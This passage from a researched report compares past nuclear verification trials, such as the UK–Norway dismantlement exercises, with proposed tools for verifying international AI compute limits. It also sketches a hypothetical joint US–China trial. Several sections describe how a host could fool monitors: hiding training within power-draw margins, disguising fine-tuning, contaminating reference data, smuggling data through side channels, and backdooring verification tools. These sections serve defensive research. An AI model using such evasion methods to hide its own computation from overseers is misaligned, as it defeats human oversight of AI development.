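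By November 2001 the parties were close to a model agreement and had largely settled the arrangements for one storage site in each country. The working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. The initiative ended in 2002 without any inspections. Shea, who had run the IAEA's side throughout, wrote that the new administrations in Washington and Moscow decided to "call it a success, and walk away". He also blamed a separate US–Russian plutonium disposal deal, which had taken up much of the political attention. A different American team negotiated that deal and told the IAEA about it only when the talks were nearly over.

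The technical work outlasted the political support for it. Scientists demonstrated a working prototype of the measuring system in 2009, and Rockwood and Shea (2015) argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still be the basis for new agreements.

### Dismantling an imaginary bomb

In 2007, Britain and Norway began working on a harder version of the problem, which was whether a country without nuclear weapons could help confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade Britain to help Norway acquire nuclear weapons and Norway to seek such help, so Britain had to keep its warhead designs secret even though the two governments were friendly.

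For their first exercises, in 2008 and 2009, Norway and the UK swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power with 10 old bombs, and British inspectors represented "Luvania", which had none. A source of radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors followed it through a mock dismantlement lasting several days, using cameras, radiation monitors and seals marked with glitter, whose random pattern is hard to copy. They also used a jointly designed information barrier, which showed a green light if there was enough of the declared material and a red one if there wasn't.

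The light on the box is useful only if both sides trust the box. The host worries that the box will leak the measurement, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green. The designers therefore used ordinary commercial components in replaceable modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and then take the old one away to examine. After the measurement, they could examine everything except the module that had processed the secret data.

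The barrier gave the right answer all four times the inspectors used it, and they reported high confidence that they had followed the same object throughout. But they could not tell whether that object had been a bomb in the first place. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) calls this the "initialization problem" and leaves it unsolved. The exercise also revealed problems that are hard to foresee on paper. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and at times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts, which let some inspectors take measurements unsupervised.

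A third exercise, in December 2010, went much worse for the inspectors. This time Britain hosted, at a real Atomic Weapons Establishment site, and the organisers told its team to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. The Norwegian inspectors received no plans of the building and could not learn how the containers were made. They left without fully understanding the facility and could not work out how to detect cheating there. The tasks differed, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, the high confidence in 2009 was clearly due in part to a host that Luvania's inspectors had called "exemplary".

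*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a later report by the two governments, distinguishes trust in the other side from confidence in one's own ability to catch it cheating. It warns that inspectors who get to know their hosts can mistake that trust for confidence, a warning that is useful when weighing the warm memories of the 1988 experiment.

By 2012 the team was testing the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and in 2014 it tested a more accurate version on standard samples. The governments still described the barrier as a research tool and said it would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

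No disarmament agreement has used this work. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, points out that Britain has cut its arsenal without letting anyone verify the cuts. He thinks the project was valuable in its early years mainly because two such countries were working together at all. Britain did much more with the United States, with which it can legally share weapon secrets. In 2011 the two allies rehearsed a dismantlement using real fissile material. This was the most realistic test, but it took place between the closest allies, so it is little evidence of whether rivals could do the same. Britain also held a meeting with China's nuclear weapons laboratory in Mianyang, but almost nothing about the meeting is public.

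Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States have continued this work together since 2015. They held a two-week exercise at a former British nuclear base in 2017. A more recent exercise at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico involved about 40 people and tested continuous monitoring as well as single inspections, according to Norway's radiation safety authority, DSA (2024).

### How the trials compare

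| Trial | Was a limit already agreed? | Who led? | Were the results published? | Did an agreement use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint explosions, 1988 | Yes, 150 kt | Governments | No, apart from leaks | Yes, the 1990 protocol |
| Seismic project, from 1986 | Yes, but the project was aimed at a complete ban | American private group, Soviet Academy | Yes | Not directly |
| Joint Seismic Program, from 1988 | Yes, 150 kt | Universities and a US agency, Soviet Academy | Yes | Its sites overlap with the 1990 protocol |
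| Black Sea, 1989 | No | American private group, Soviet Academy | Yes | No |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | No | Governments and the IAEA | In outline | No |
| UK–Norway, from 2007 | No, an imaginary treaty | Governments | Yes, including full designs | No |

An existing limit seems to have mattered most. In 1988 both governments had already promised to keep their nuclear tests below 150 kt, so better measurement had a specific gap to fill. Under the Trilateral Initiative, each country would have decided for itself what material to submit and when, and new leaders could drop the project without breaking a promise. With so few cases, timing could explain the same pattern, since the 1988 tests took place while US–Soviet relations were improving and the Trilateral Initiative was disrupted by two changes of president. But the two explanations are compatible, because a limit already in force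 gives the next government a reason to finish the work.

Government leadership brought access to the most secret sites, but the Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway work show that it was not enough to produce an agreement. Private scientists were much faster. The Council had a station running seven weeks after proposing it, whereas the official joint tests took 16 months from the first Soviet suggestion to the first explosion. But only the American side of the private trials was truly private. Velikhov advised Gorbachev, and a Soviet weapons designer later said that Gorbachev had personally ordered the navy's warhead to be made available, over the designer's objections. The Council had no sponsor of that rank in Washington, so it could not get its Soviet colleagues to their own stations in Nevada.

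Publishing a trial's data or designs had little to do with whether a treaty followed. The one trial that fed directly into a treaty kept its data secret, while Britain and Norway put the complete design and software of their information barrier online but have no treaty to use it in. Publication mattered more to people outside the trials. Other researchers have since analysed the British and Norwegian design, and in 2011 the Black Sea data was still the only unclassified gamma-ray measurement of a nuclear warhead. The drawback of publishing that measurement was that it let Livermore analyse the warhead.

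## What would an AI compute agreement have to check, and how well do the tools work?

The 1988 experiment could compare two instruments because a treaty had already fixed what they had to measure. Researchers are designing instruments to measure AI compute before any treaty has set a limit on it. The closest equivalents are a few reporting thresholds. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10^26. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such rules depend on figures reported by developers, which the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent way to check.

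### The claims to be checked

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, leaving smaller users alone. To enforce such rules, inspectors would have to confirm that:

1. Declared work is what its owner says it is. This covers which model the chips trained or ran, on what data, and how the model did in any safety test the rules require.
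2. Known datacenters do no undeclared work.
3. Nobody has a large hidden datacenter, or a large collection of chips scattered over many places.

Suppose a government declares that a datacenter spent three months on inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. It could have run a different model from the one it declared, trained a new model on the same chips at night, or trained one in a building it never declared. A tool that detects one of these deceptions may be useless against the others, just as CORRTEX was useless against an unannounced nuclear test.

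### Counting the compute

The basic sum is simple, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies do it for each customer:

compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves. Take 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds:

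10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

This is three times the European threshold and about a third of the old American threshold of 10^26 operations. The same cluster would need 289 days to reach the American threshold.

Inspectors could count the chips and look up their peak speed, but only the operator knows the utilisation. If it was really 60%, the total would be 4.7 × 10^25. A chip's peak speed is also higher with less precise number formats, so an agreement would have to specify which operations count. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, can do 19.5 trillion operations per second in one 32-bit format and 624 trillion, 32 times as many, with 8-bit integers.

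Compute is also easier to split up than a nuclear explosion. A developer can spread a project over many months and several cloud companies, which is why the chip-export proposal calls for those companies to share information. The total amount of compute used does not show whether the chips were training a model or running one, since the same chips can do both.

### Recording network traffic and re-running the work

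The most complete public design for checking declared work dates from June 2026. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes equipment that rival states could add to existing datacenters. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies how states could verify limits on AI development. The system would work like this:

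1. Guards, cameras and sensors ensure that a group of a few hundred chips can communicate with the outside world only through certain cables.
2. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic and turns each batch into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The visiting side receives only the hashes.
3. The host keeps the original data, along with a list of the jobs that produced it.
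4. Later, the visiting side picks some hashes at random, and the host must feed the matching data into a sealed computer room in its own datacenter.
5. Three sets of computers in that room (one trusted by the host, one by the visitors and one by a third party) check the data against the hashes and re-run the jobs.
6. If all three agree, the room releases a short verdict to both sides.

The host does not have to trust the visitors' taps, because an optical splitter gives it a copy of everything they send out. The host can recompute the hashes and would notice anything extra. The splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope. Cankaya chose this approach because arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

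Random sampling lets the visitors check only a small share of the records. If a fraction p of the records is false and the visitors check n of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Checking 3,000 records gives a 95% chance of catching a host that has falsified one in every 1,000, whether there are a million records or a trillion. In the example above, a thousandth of the work would be about 3 × 10^22 operations, far below either reporting threshold.

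Sampling is much worse at finding rare violations. If only one record in a million is false, 3,000 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Cankaya also wants the system to catch a host that uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, and a small campaign might leave very few records.

The re-run has to match the original exactly, or the host could hide messages in the differences. Exact matching is difficult because chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Cankaya proposes that the host record everything that affects the rounding, including the chip model, the software versions and how many requests the chips handled together. He has demonstrated exact replay on a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), using software he describes as an unoptimised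 proof of concept.

The taps record only what crosses the cables. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their version of the device is meant to keep the results of secret work from leaving the datacenter, and would not directly stop the work itself. A host might still smuggle the results out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to hold such leaks below about a kilobit per second, but not to eliminate them. At that rate, a host could smuggle out about 1 gigabyte in 90 days, which is a tiny part of a large model. The same rate would carry about 20 words of English per second, enough to export the answers from a secret model that stays inside.

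Training is harder to monitor than inference. The chips in a large training run exchange far more data than a datacenter sends to its customers, so either the guarded area must include the whole cluster or the taps must sample extremely fast internal links. Engineers have not yet shown that simple optical splitters work on the fastest links under realistic conditions.

Most of this system has not been built, although stock exchanges and telephone companies already use ordinary network taps. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, a statistical method that can check a model's output even when the re-run does not match exactly. Amodo's *AI Verification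 is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* names the 1988 experiment as an inspiration but gives no results from the pilot.

### Proof without a re-run

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed room unnecessary. It is a mathematical certificate that a computation gave a particular result, and it does not reveal the secret inputs. The visiting side would not need to have its own computers in the datacenter or trust the host's chips.

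The obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. Cankaya cites a test in which one A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. At that speed, proving 3,000 randomly chosen passes would take one chip 28 days, or 100 chips about seven hours. That would be practical for spot checks on a model of that size, but leading models are much larger.

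*Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* reports that earlier proof systems got no further than models of around 13 billion parameters and could handle only inference or light fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). These systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips perform, because they replace the chips' rounded arithmetic with whole numbers. A proof covers only the work that the host chooses to prove, so it can't rule out a secret training run on the same chips.

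### Measuring power

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply should limit how much work a host can hide. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight that limit would be if the host was trying to cheat. A meter shows only the total:

total energy = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead

The host controls how much energy each operation takes, because this depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the numbers it multiplies. The visitors therefore have to accept any total that honest work could have produced at its least efficient. A cheat would do the declared work as efficiently as possible and spend the energy it saved on hidden work:

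most hidden work = (declared work × range of energy per operation + spare overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose the declared work is 100 units, and each unit could plausibly take between 1 and 1.5 joules. A cheat who uses 1 joule per unit has 50 joules to spare. If each hidden unit takes half a joule, the cheat can do 100 of them, doubling the work without raising suspicion.

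Measurements on A100 chips gave results almost as bad. In the worst case, hidden work could equal 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format. This assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, which may not be possible in practice. But even a specific schedule designed to match honest energy use could hide work equal to at least 41% of that capacity. If the example cluster behaved the same way, that would be about 3.2 × 10^25 operations, enough for a second training run as large as the first.

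The best result, 5.9%, required extra restrictions on the host, including letting the visitors re-run the declared work under known conditions. Even then, the host could still hide about 4.6 × 10^24 operations on the example cluster, roughly half the European threshold. A power meter is therefore much more useful with recomputation than on its own.

### Recognising training from its power pattern

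The pattern of power use over time carries more information than the total. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises two studies from 2026 in which researchers trained software to recognise that pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current entering a chip and identified training with 97% accuracy, even for families of models that were not in their software's training data. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% on nine types of chip, using the chips' own readings.

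Both studies also tested disguised training. Detection stayed high against most disguises but fell sharply against a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. Rahman and Tajdari's method caught only 43% of it in one version. Gargiulo and Kulp's caught between 48% and 88%. Adding a test for the moment when training updates the model brought their detection rate back to at least 98%.

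In his own test, published in November 2026, Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He gave his software examples of permitted work only (inference and idling) and had it flag anything that looked different, so he didn't need to anticipate every disguise. The software raised an alarm when it flagged three out of five consecutive five-second windows.

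On the test day he hid bursts of training, lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 bursts that he scored, usually within about 3 seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, though, and the chip was in use for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours.

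The method's main weakness is the recording of permitted work, which the visitors have to make on the host's chips. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 he used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. The visitors could test the monitor with a known training run, but in this case it would still have detected ordinary training and passed. American seismologists faced a similar problem with the yields that Moscow reported for its own tests.

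This is the strongest test of a power-based tool so far, but it used only one chip and one small model of 168 million parameters. It also did not include the form of low-rank adaptation that had defeated the earlier detectors, or a cheat who studied the monitor and then adjusted the disguise.

The amount of traffic on a datacenter's internal network is another clue, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy by combining network traffic, power use and readings from the chips, though nobody was trying to hide anything when it was tested.

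### Limiting the links between chips

An agreement could also try to make large training runs impractical in datacenters meant only for inference. Groups of a few hundred chips can run a model while sending little more than text to the outside. The rules could therefore allow fast connections within each group but only slow ones between groups.

If a model has a trillion parameters and each training update takes 2 bytes per parameter, sending one update between groups moves 2 terabytes. That takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit link but almost four and a half hours over a 1-gigabit link, and a long training run needs many thousands of updates. A group working alone could not do much damage, because 300 chips would take a year to perform about 4 × 10^24 operations at the speed and utilisation in the earlier example.

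Inspectors could check the cables without learning anything about the host's models. But limiting links would not show what the chips are doing, and it would not stop a host from fine-tuning an existing model within one group. Developers are also finding ways to train models over slow connections by exchanging updates less often or compressing them. Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to compute-based controls. Link limits are still only a proposal, and their value would depend on how quickly these training methods improve.

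### Reports signed by the chip

Some AI chips can already produce signed reports about the software they are running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, it measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with that key. An outsider can then check the signature. Nvidia's H100 uses this to support secure enclaves, sealed environments whose data even the machine's owner should not be able to read.

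OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested such an enclave in 2024 with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that a developer does not want to hand its model to a tester, who in turn does not want to show the developer its questions. In the pilot, a researcher wrote a test using dummy data, both organisations approved the code, and each sent its real material to the enclave in encrypted form. Only the researcher received the results.

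The material was not secret, however. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the government's questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The exercise tested whether two organisations could approve a joint computation, but it did not test how well the enclave would resist a determined attacker.

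OpenMined later repeated the exercise with real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, an AI evaluation institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers could not see the model, and Google could not see the questions or answers. All the parties took part willingly, and the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud service, so the test provides little evidence about whether the United States and China could rely on the same technology.

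An enclave can show that a particular model was run on a particular test, but it does not count the operations in a training run or reveal what the host is doing on other chips. Counting operations would require a tamper-resistant meter in the chip. One design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks over a chip, together taking up less than 1% of its area. Each block would use up an allowance as the chip worked and stop the chip when the allowance ran out.

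Current AI chips already have performance counters that track operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against cheating. No one has yet built a working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop one, and that it would take another 4 years for enough datacenters to have the new chips.

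### Locating chips by signal delay

A signed reply can also show roughly where a chip is. A trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the number was sent, the round trip was at most 1,000 km, so the chip must be within 500 km of the computer.

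A fast reply can confirm that a chip is near a declared site, because the host cannot make the signal travel faster. A slow reply is ambiguous, because the host can delay it to make the chip look farther away. Even a fast reply does not show what the chip is doing, and it provides no evidence about chips that never respond. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also answer from the declared site while the chip worked elsewhere.

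The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by the organisation's scientific advisers, lists the location of compute among the things that states could verify now or soon. A startup, Lucid Computing, is preparing to test location checks against deliberate attack. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers, each with eight H100 chips, on which the company will check three claims, starting with where the computing takes place. An independent team will try to defeat the checks. Lucid has promised to publish the results even if its tools fail, but the document describes only the plan.

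### Inspectors and hidden datacenters

None of the tools described so far can find an undeclared datacenter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests looking for AI chips' heavy electricity use and the heat they give off. Satellites can detect the heat without the host's permission, and governments may be willing to share electricity records because such records are less sensitive than other intelligence. Inspectors would then visit suspicious buildings and look for chips.

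This should work well for large sites. If each chip uses about 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the example cluster of 10,000 would need about 12 megawatts. But a cheat willing to take a year could reach 10^25 operations with about 800 chips at the same speed and utilisation, using roughly 1 megawatt. Many ordinary businesses use that much, and neither heat nor electricity records show whether a computer is training a model or forecasting the weather. Satellites could help to enforce a high limit on compute, but enforcing a limit of 10^25 operations would depend much more on records of chip sales, informants and spies.

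Inspectors at a declared site could count the chips, compare them with an inventory and check that nobody had bypassed the network taps, but they could not tell by looking at a chip what it had computed the week before. Baker and colleagues also recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. These measures need no new technology, so states could begin them quickly, though their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

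### How far the tools have got

| Tool | What it could help to check | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps with recomputation | Declared work, and undeclared work in known datacenters | Mostly on paper; Amodo is building a pilot |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Declared work | Prototypes for models of up to about 13 billion parameters |
| Power measurement | Undeclared work in known datacenters | Prototypes tested on individual chips |
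| Limits on links | Large training runs in known datacenters | On paper |
| Signed reports from enclaves | Which model took a test | In commercial use; tested between cooperating organisations |
| Compute meters in chips | Amount of compute used | On paper |
| Location by signal delay | Where known chips are | Part of Lucid's planned tests |
| Satellites, power records and inspectors | Numbers of chips, and hidden datacenters | Established methods, not specific to AI |

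Baker and colleagues thought of plausible ways to overcome every obstacle they identified, but they expect that a cheater could get around the technical tools until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, estimates that serious efforts could make datacenter verification possible within a few years. These estimates are compatible, but neither is based on a test of a complete system, and the individual tests have been tiny compared with the datacenters an agreement would cover.

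### Inside the chip or around it?

The closest parallel to the rivalry between CORRTEX and seismology is a disagreement over where to put the monitoring equipment. Some researchers want to build it into future chips, while others want to add it to datacenters around existing chips.

The argument for building verification into the chip is that the best information about a chip's work is on the chip itself. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Signed reports could also reach the other side over a network, so foreign inspectors might not need to visit often. Some of the technology is already in commercial use because customers want it for security.

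Cankaya opposes relying on this approach between rivals because one side would have to trust chips from the other. Saboteurs can hide a flaw in a chip by slightly changing the chemical treatment of the silicon during manufacture, without adding any components. Such a change is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. A host might also fear that a foreign meter that can stop a chip at an agreed limit could stop it at other times. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action.

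Added equipment avoids much of this problem and would work with chips already in use. Cankaya's target is a system that states could install in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, but no one has shown that a real system could meet it. His approach also needs guards, cameras, controlled cables and a sealed room containing foreign computers, all inside some of the host's most valuable buildings. A reader of the forum version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* (2026), argued for starting with a more modest early warning system, which would recognise types of work without having to prove what every job was.

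The comparison with 1988 is useful but inexact. Like CORRTEX, monitoring built into the chip measures close to the source and may depend on technology from one side. But CORRTEX also brought foreigners and their equipment to a secret site, and in AI it is mainly the tools added around the chips that would do this.

Inspectors could also check CORRTEX against seismology, because both methods estimated yield. AI tools would allow this only in part, because a meter in the chip would count operations, while recomputation would confirm what the declared operations were. If the meter showed 5 × 10^25 operations and the recomputed jobs accounted for only 3 × 10^25, inspectors would know that 2 × 10^25 operations were unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues favour combining tools for this reason.

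The evidence for added equipment comes from a fairly small group. Baker co-wrote both the 2025 framework and the study of power meters, and Amodo, which is developing network taps, provided the chip and probe for Kimpson's experiment. This overlap does not make their results wrong, and the power study was unfavourable to a tool that Baker's framework had recommended. But the equipment has been tested far less than CORRTEX, which the United States had used on about 100 nuclear tests before offering it to Moscow. Kimpson's monitor has worked on one chip, and the tamper-resistant meter has not been built yet.

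## How could rival states test compute verification together?

Chinese and Western researchers have started to work on this question together. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Chinese and Western scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation and examine how broad goals for AI could become specific, checkable claims. They group verification methods under oversight, proof and infrastructure, and discuss how to do verification research that both countries would trust. They say the methods vary in maturity, and that workable arrangements will need more research and testing, with officials and industry involved.

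Other proposals are more modest. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) recommends that the United States and China share selected information about emerging threats and about how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported a Chinese proposal from May 2026 for joint or parallel exercises based on hypothetical AI risks. In a parallel exercise, each country could run the exercise at home and compare results with the other afterwards.

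Testing for dangerous abilities may be a harder place to start than verification, because a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain knowledge about such weapons. Bucknall and colleagues therefore rate cooperation on model testing as more difficult than on verification or on written safety standards.

### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues assess joint research for four dangers: it could advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. Joint work on verification poses little of the first two dangers when a tool only confirms something its owner already knows.

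The risk of exposing secrets depends on the monitoring equipment. If two countries jointly designed a monitor built into a chip, they might have to share detailed knowledge of their hardware. A monitor that works without such knowledge avoids much of this problem, which is a reason to start a joint trial with equipment placed outside the chips.

The opportunity to do harm is harder to deal with, because a partner could hide a backdoor in the verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This works better for software than for hardware, since publishing a chip's design does not prove that the finished chip matches it.

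They also point to the Open Skies Treaty as a useful precedent for limiting the information a tool can collect. Under the treaty, countries fly unarmed planes over each other's territory using only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being observed can inspect the plane before it takes off or insist on supplying its own plane.

### The closest thing to a published plan

Baker and colleagues suggest starting with pilot projects, then having world-class experts attack the systems, and only then manufacturing and adopting them. The attackers could be intelligence agencies or entrants in an international competition. Little of this work has been funded. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach, which builds guarantees into chips. That is about a sixth of the cost of the 1988 Nevada explosion, even before adjusting for inflation.

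Lucid Computing is preparing the most detailed published trial, in Europe with 16 H100 chips. A government-funded research institute hosts the equipment and plans the attacks, which Lucid does not see in advance. The attackers will try to swap firmware, fake signed reports and power readings, hide network traffic and tamper with the machines. Lucid allows 18 months for the project. It says the result will not be good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has solved how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips.

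Lucid's plan improves on the 1988 experiment by separating the people who build a tool from those who try to break it. But it involves one company and one host, and neither is trying to protect secrets from a rival state.

### A trial with a cluster in each country

The joint trial described below is hypothetical. The source is named for each feature that comes from published work or the 1988 experiment. The overall plan, the neutral referee, the numbers of sessions and the test for leaked secrets are inferences from that material.

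Each country provides a guarded room with 16 AI chips and no connection to outside networks. Both governments install their own verification tools in both rooms. A referee that both accept, probably an institute in a third country, supplies the models and decides what the chips do. The trial then runs as follows:

1. Specialists visit each other's site and agree on the power supply, cabling and positions of the instruments.
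2. Each side ships its instruments, and both sides inspect them.
3. The referee runs some jobs openly so that both teams can calibrate their tools. They then fix the level at which each tool raises an alarm.
4. The referee runs thousands of ten-minute sessions without telling the teams what is in them. Most follow the rules, for example by running only inference. Some contain a violation, such as hidden training.
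5. Each team gives the referee a verdict on every session before it learns any answers.
6. Each side then attacks the other's tools in any way it likes.
7. The referee publishes the results.

Much of this comes from 1988, but several of the choices made then are worth changing.

| Choice in 1988 | In an AI trial | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experts visited each other's sites first | Keep | Visitors cannot plan a measurement without knowing the building |
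| One explosion in each country | Keep both sites, but run thousands of sessions | Computing jobs are cheap to repeat |
| Both methods allowed at both sites | Keep, and make it compulsory | The US government chose not to record seismic waves near the Soviet test |
| Visitors brought their own equipment | Keep, with spare copies for inspection | Each side trusts its own tools most |
| Each side supplied data on five past tests | Replace with open calibration jobs | Nobody has to take the host's word |
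| The host exploded its own device | Replace with the referee's public models | The host has no design to hide |
| One cable reading counted as the true yield | Drop | The referee knows the answer |
| The White House announced success on the day of the second test | Agree on pass marks first | Neither side can adjust the standard to the result |
| The results stayed secret | Drop | Outside experts can check the conclusions |

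Running the tools side by side matters because it lets the two states compare them. Under an early plan for 1988, which Robert Barker described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets to Hold Joint Nuclear Tests*, the Americans would have shown CORRTEX in Kazakhstan and the Soviets would have shown their preferred method in Nevada, which would have demonstrated both methods without comparing them.

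*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes three ways to check a sample of declared work without exposing it, and the same trial could compare them. The host can re-run the work inside an enclosure that the visitors control, the visitors can re-run it inside one that the host controls, or the host can supply a zero-knowledge proof. Rivals may well disagree about which is safest, so the referee could put the same 100 jobs through all three and record the errors, delays and cost.

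### Knowing the right answer

The 1988 experiment had no independent value for the yield to check the measurements against. In a test of compute verification, a referee can set the computing work and so know the correct answer before anyone measures it.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token. If the referee trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 640 million tokens, that takes about 3.84 × 10^18 operations. Sixteen chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, would finish in ten minutes. Because the referee knows the total, it can tell that a tool reporting 3.5 × 10^18 operations is 9% too low and that another reporting 4.5 × 10^18 is 17% too high.

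The referee can also plant violations, such as an undeclared training run hidden among ordinary users' requests, a model swapped for a similar one, a false entry in the job records, or a chip moved to another building. Before the sessions start, the referee gives both governments a hash of the full list of planted violations. When the referee publishes the list at the end, they can confirm that nobody has altered it.

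The list must stay secret. Harack (2026) warns in *AI Verification* that a host who knows the details of a test can prepare work that passes it while defeating its purpose. The host of a trial might also want a rival's tool to fail, perhaps because it finds the tool too intrusive. The referee's staff should therefore operate the computers and wipe the computers' memory between sessions.

### Misses and false alarms

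A verification tool can miss a violation or raise a false alarm during honest work. Making the tool more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a trial has to measure both. If it measured only misses, a monitor that sounded an alarm in every session would get a perfect score despite being useless.

Suppose a tool misses 5% of violations. The chance that it catches 59 in a row is:

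0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

That is just under 5%, so if a tool catches all 59 planted violations, the organisers can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. With 58 violations the chance would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of Cankaya's proposal, gives the rule of thumb that after n checks with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a miss rate below 1% at the same confidence, a tool would have to catch 299 out of 299 violations.

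Two explosions could not have supported a claim like this. If each had been a pass-or-fail test and the tool had passed both, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 78%. Barker told reporters in November 1987 that the negotiators would not know whether one or two explosions at each site were enough until they designed the experiment (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Nuclear tests were too expensive to run the dozens needed to support such a claim statistically.

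A good tool will often fail a test that requires a perfect score. A tool that misses only 1% of violations has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59. Testers could instead plant more violations and allow a miss or two, which would support the same conclusion while failing fewer good tools.

| Misses allowed | Violations needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Chance that a tool with a 1% miss rate passes |
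|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The two governments would have to choose a row before the trial. If they started with 59 violations and added more each time the tool missed one, a poor tool would have extra chances to pass.

The violations also have to vary. If the referee planted ten violations of each of six kinds and the tool caught all 60, its average miss rate on that mixture would be below 5%. But ten catches show only that the miss rate for any one kind is below 26%, and a real cheat would use the kind that worked best. Kimpson's power monitor caught all 188 hidden bursts of training in one test, which implies a miss rate below about 1.6% for bursts like those, but it completely missed one kind of hidden training when its reference data was contaminated. Testing six kinds with 124 violations each would take 744 sessions.

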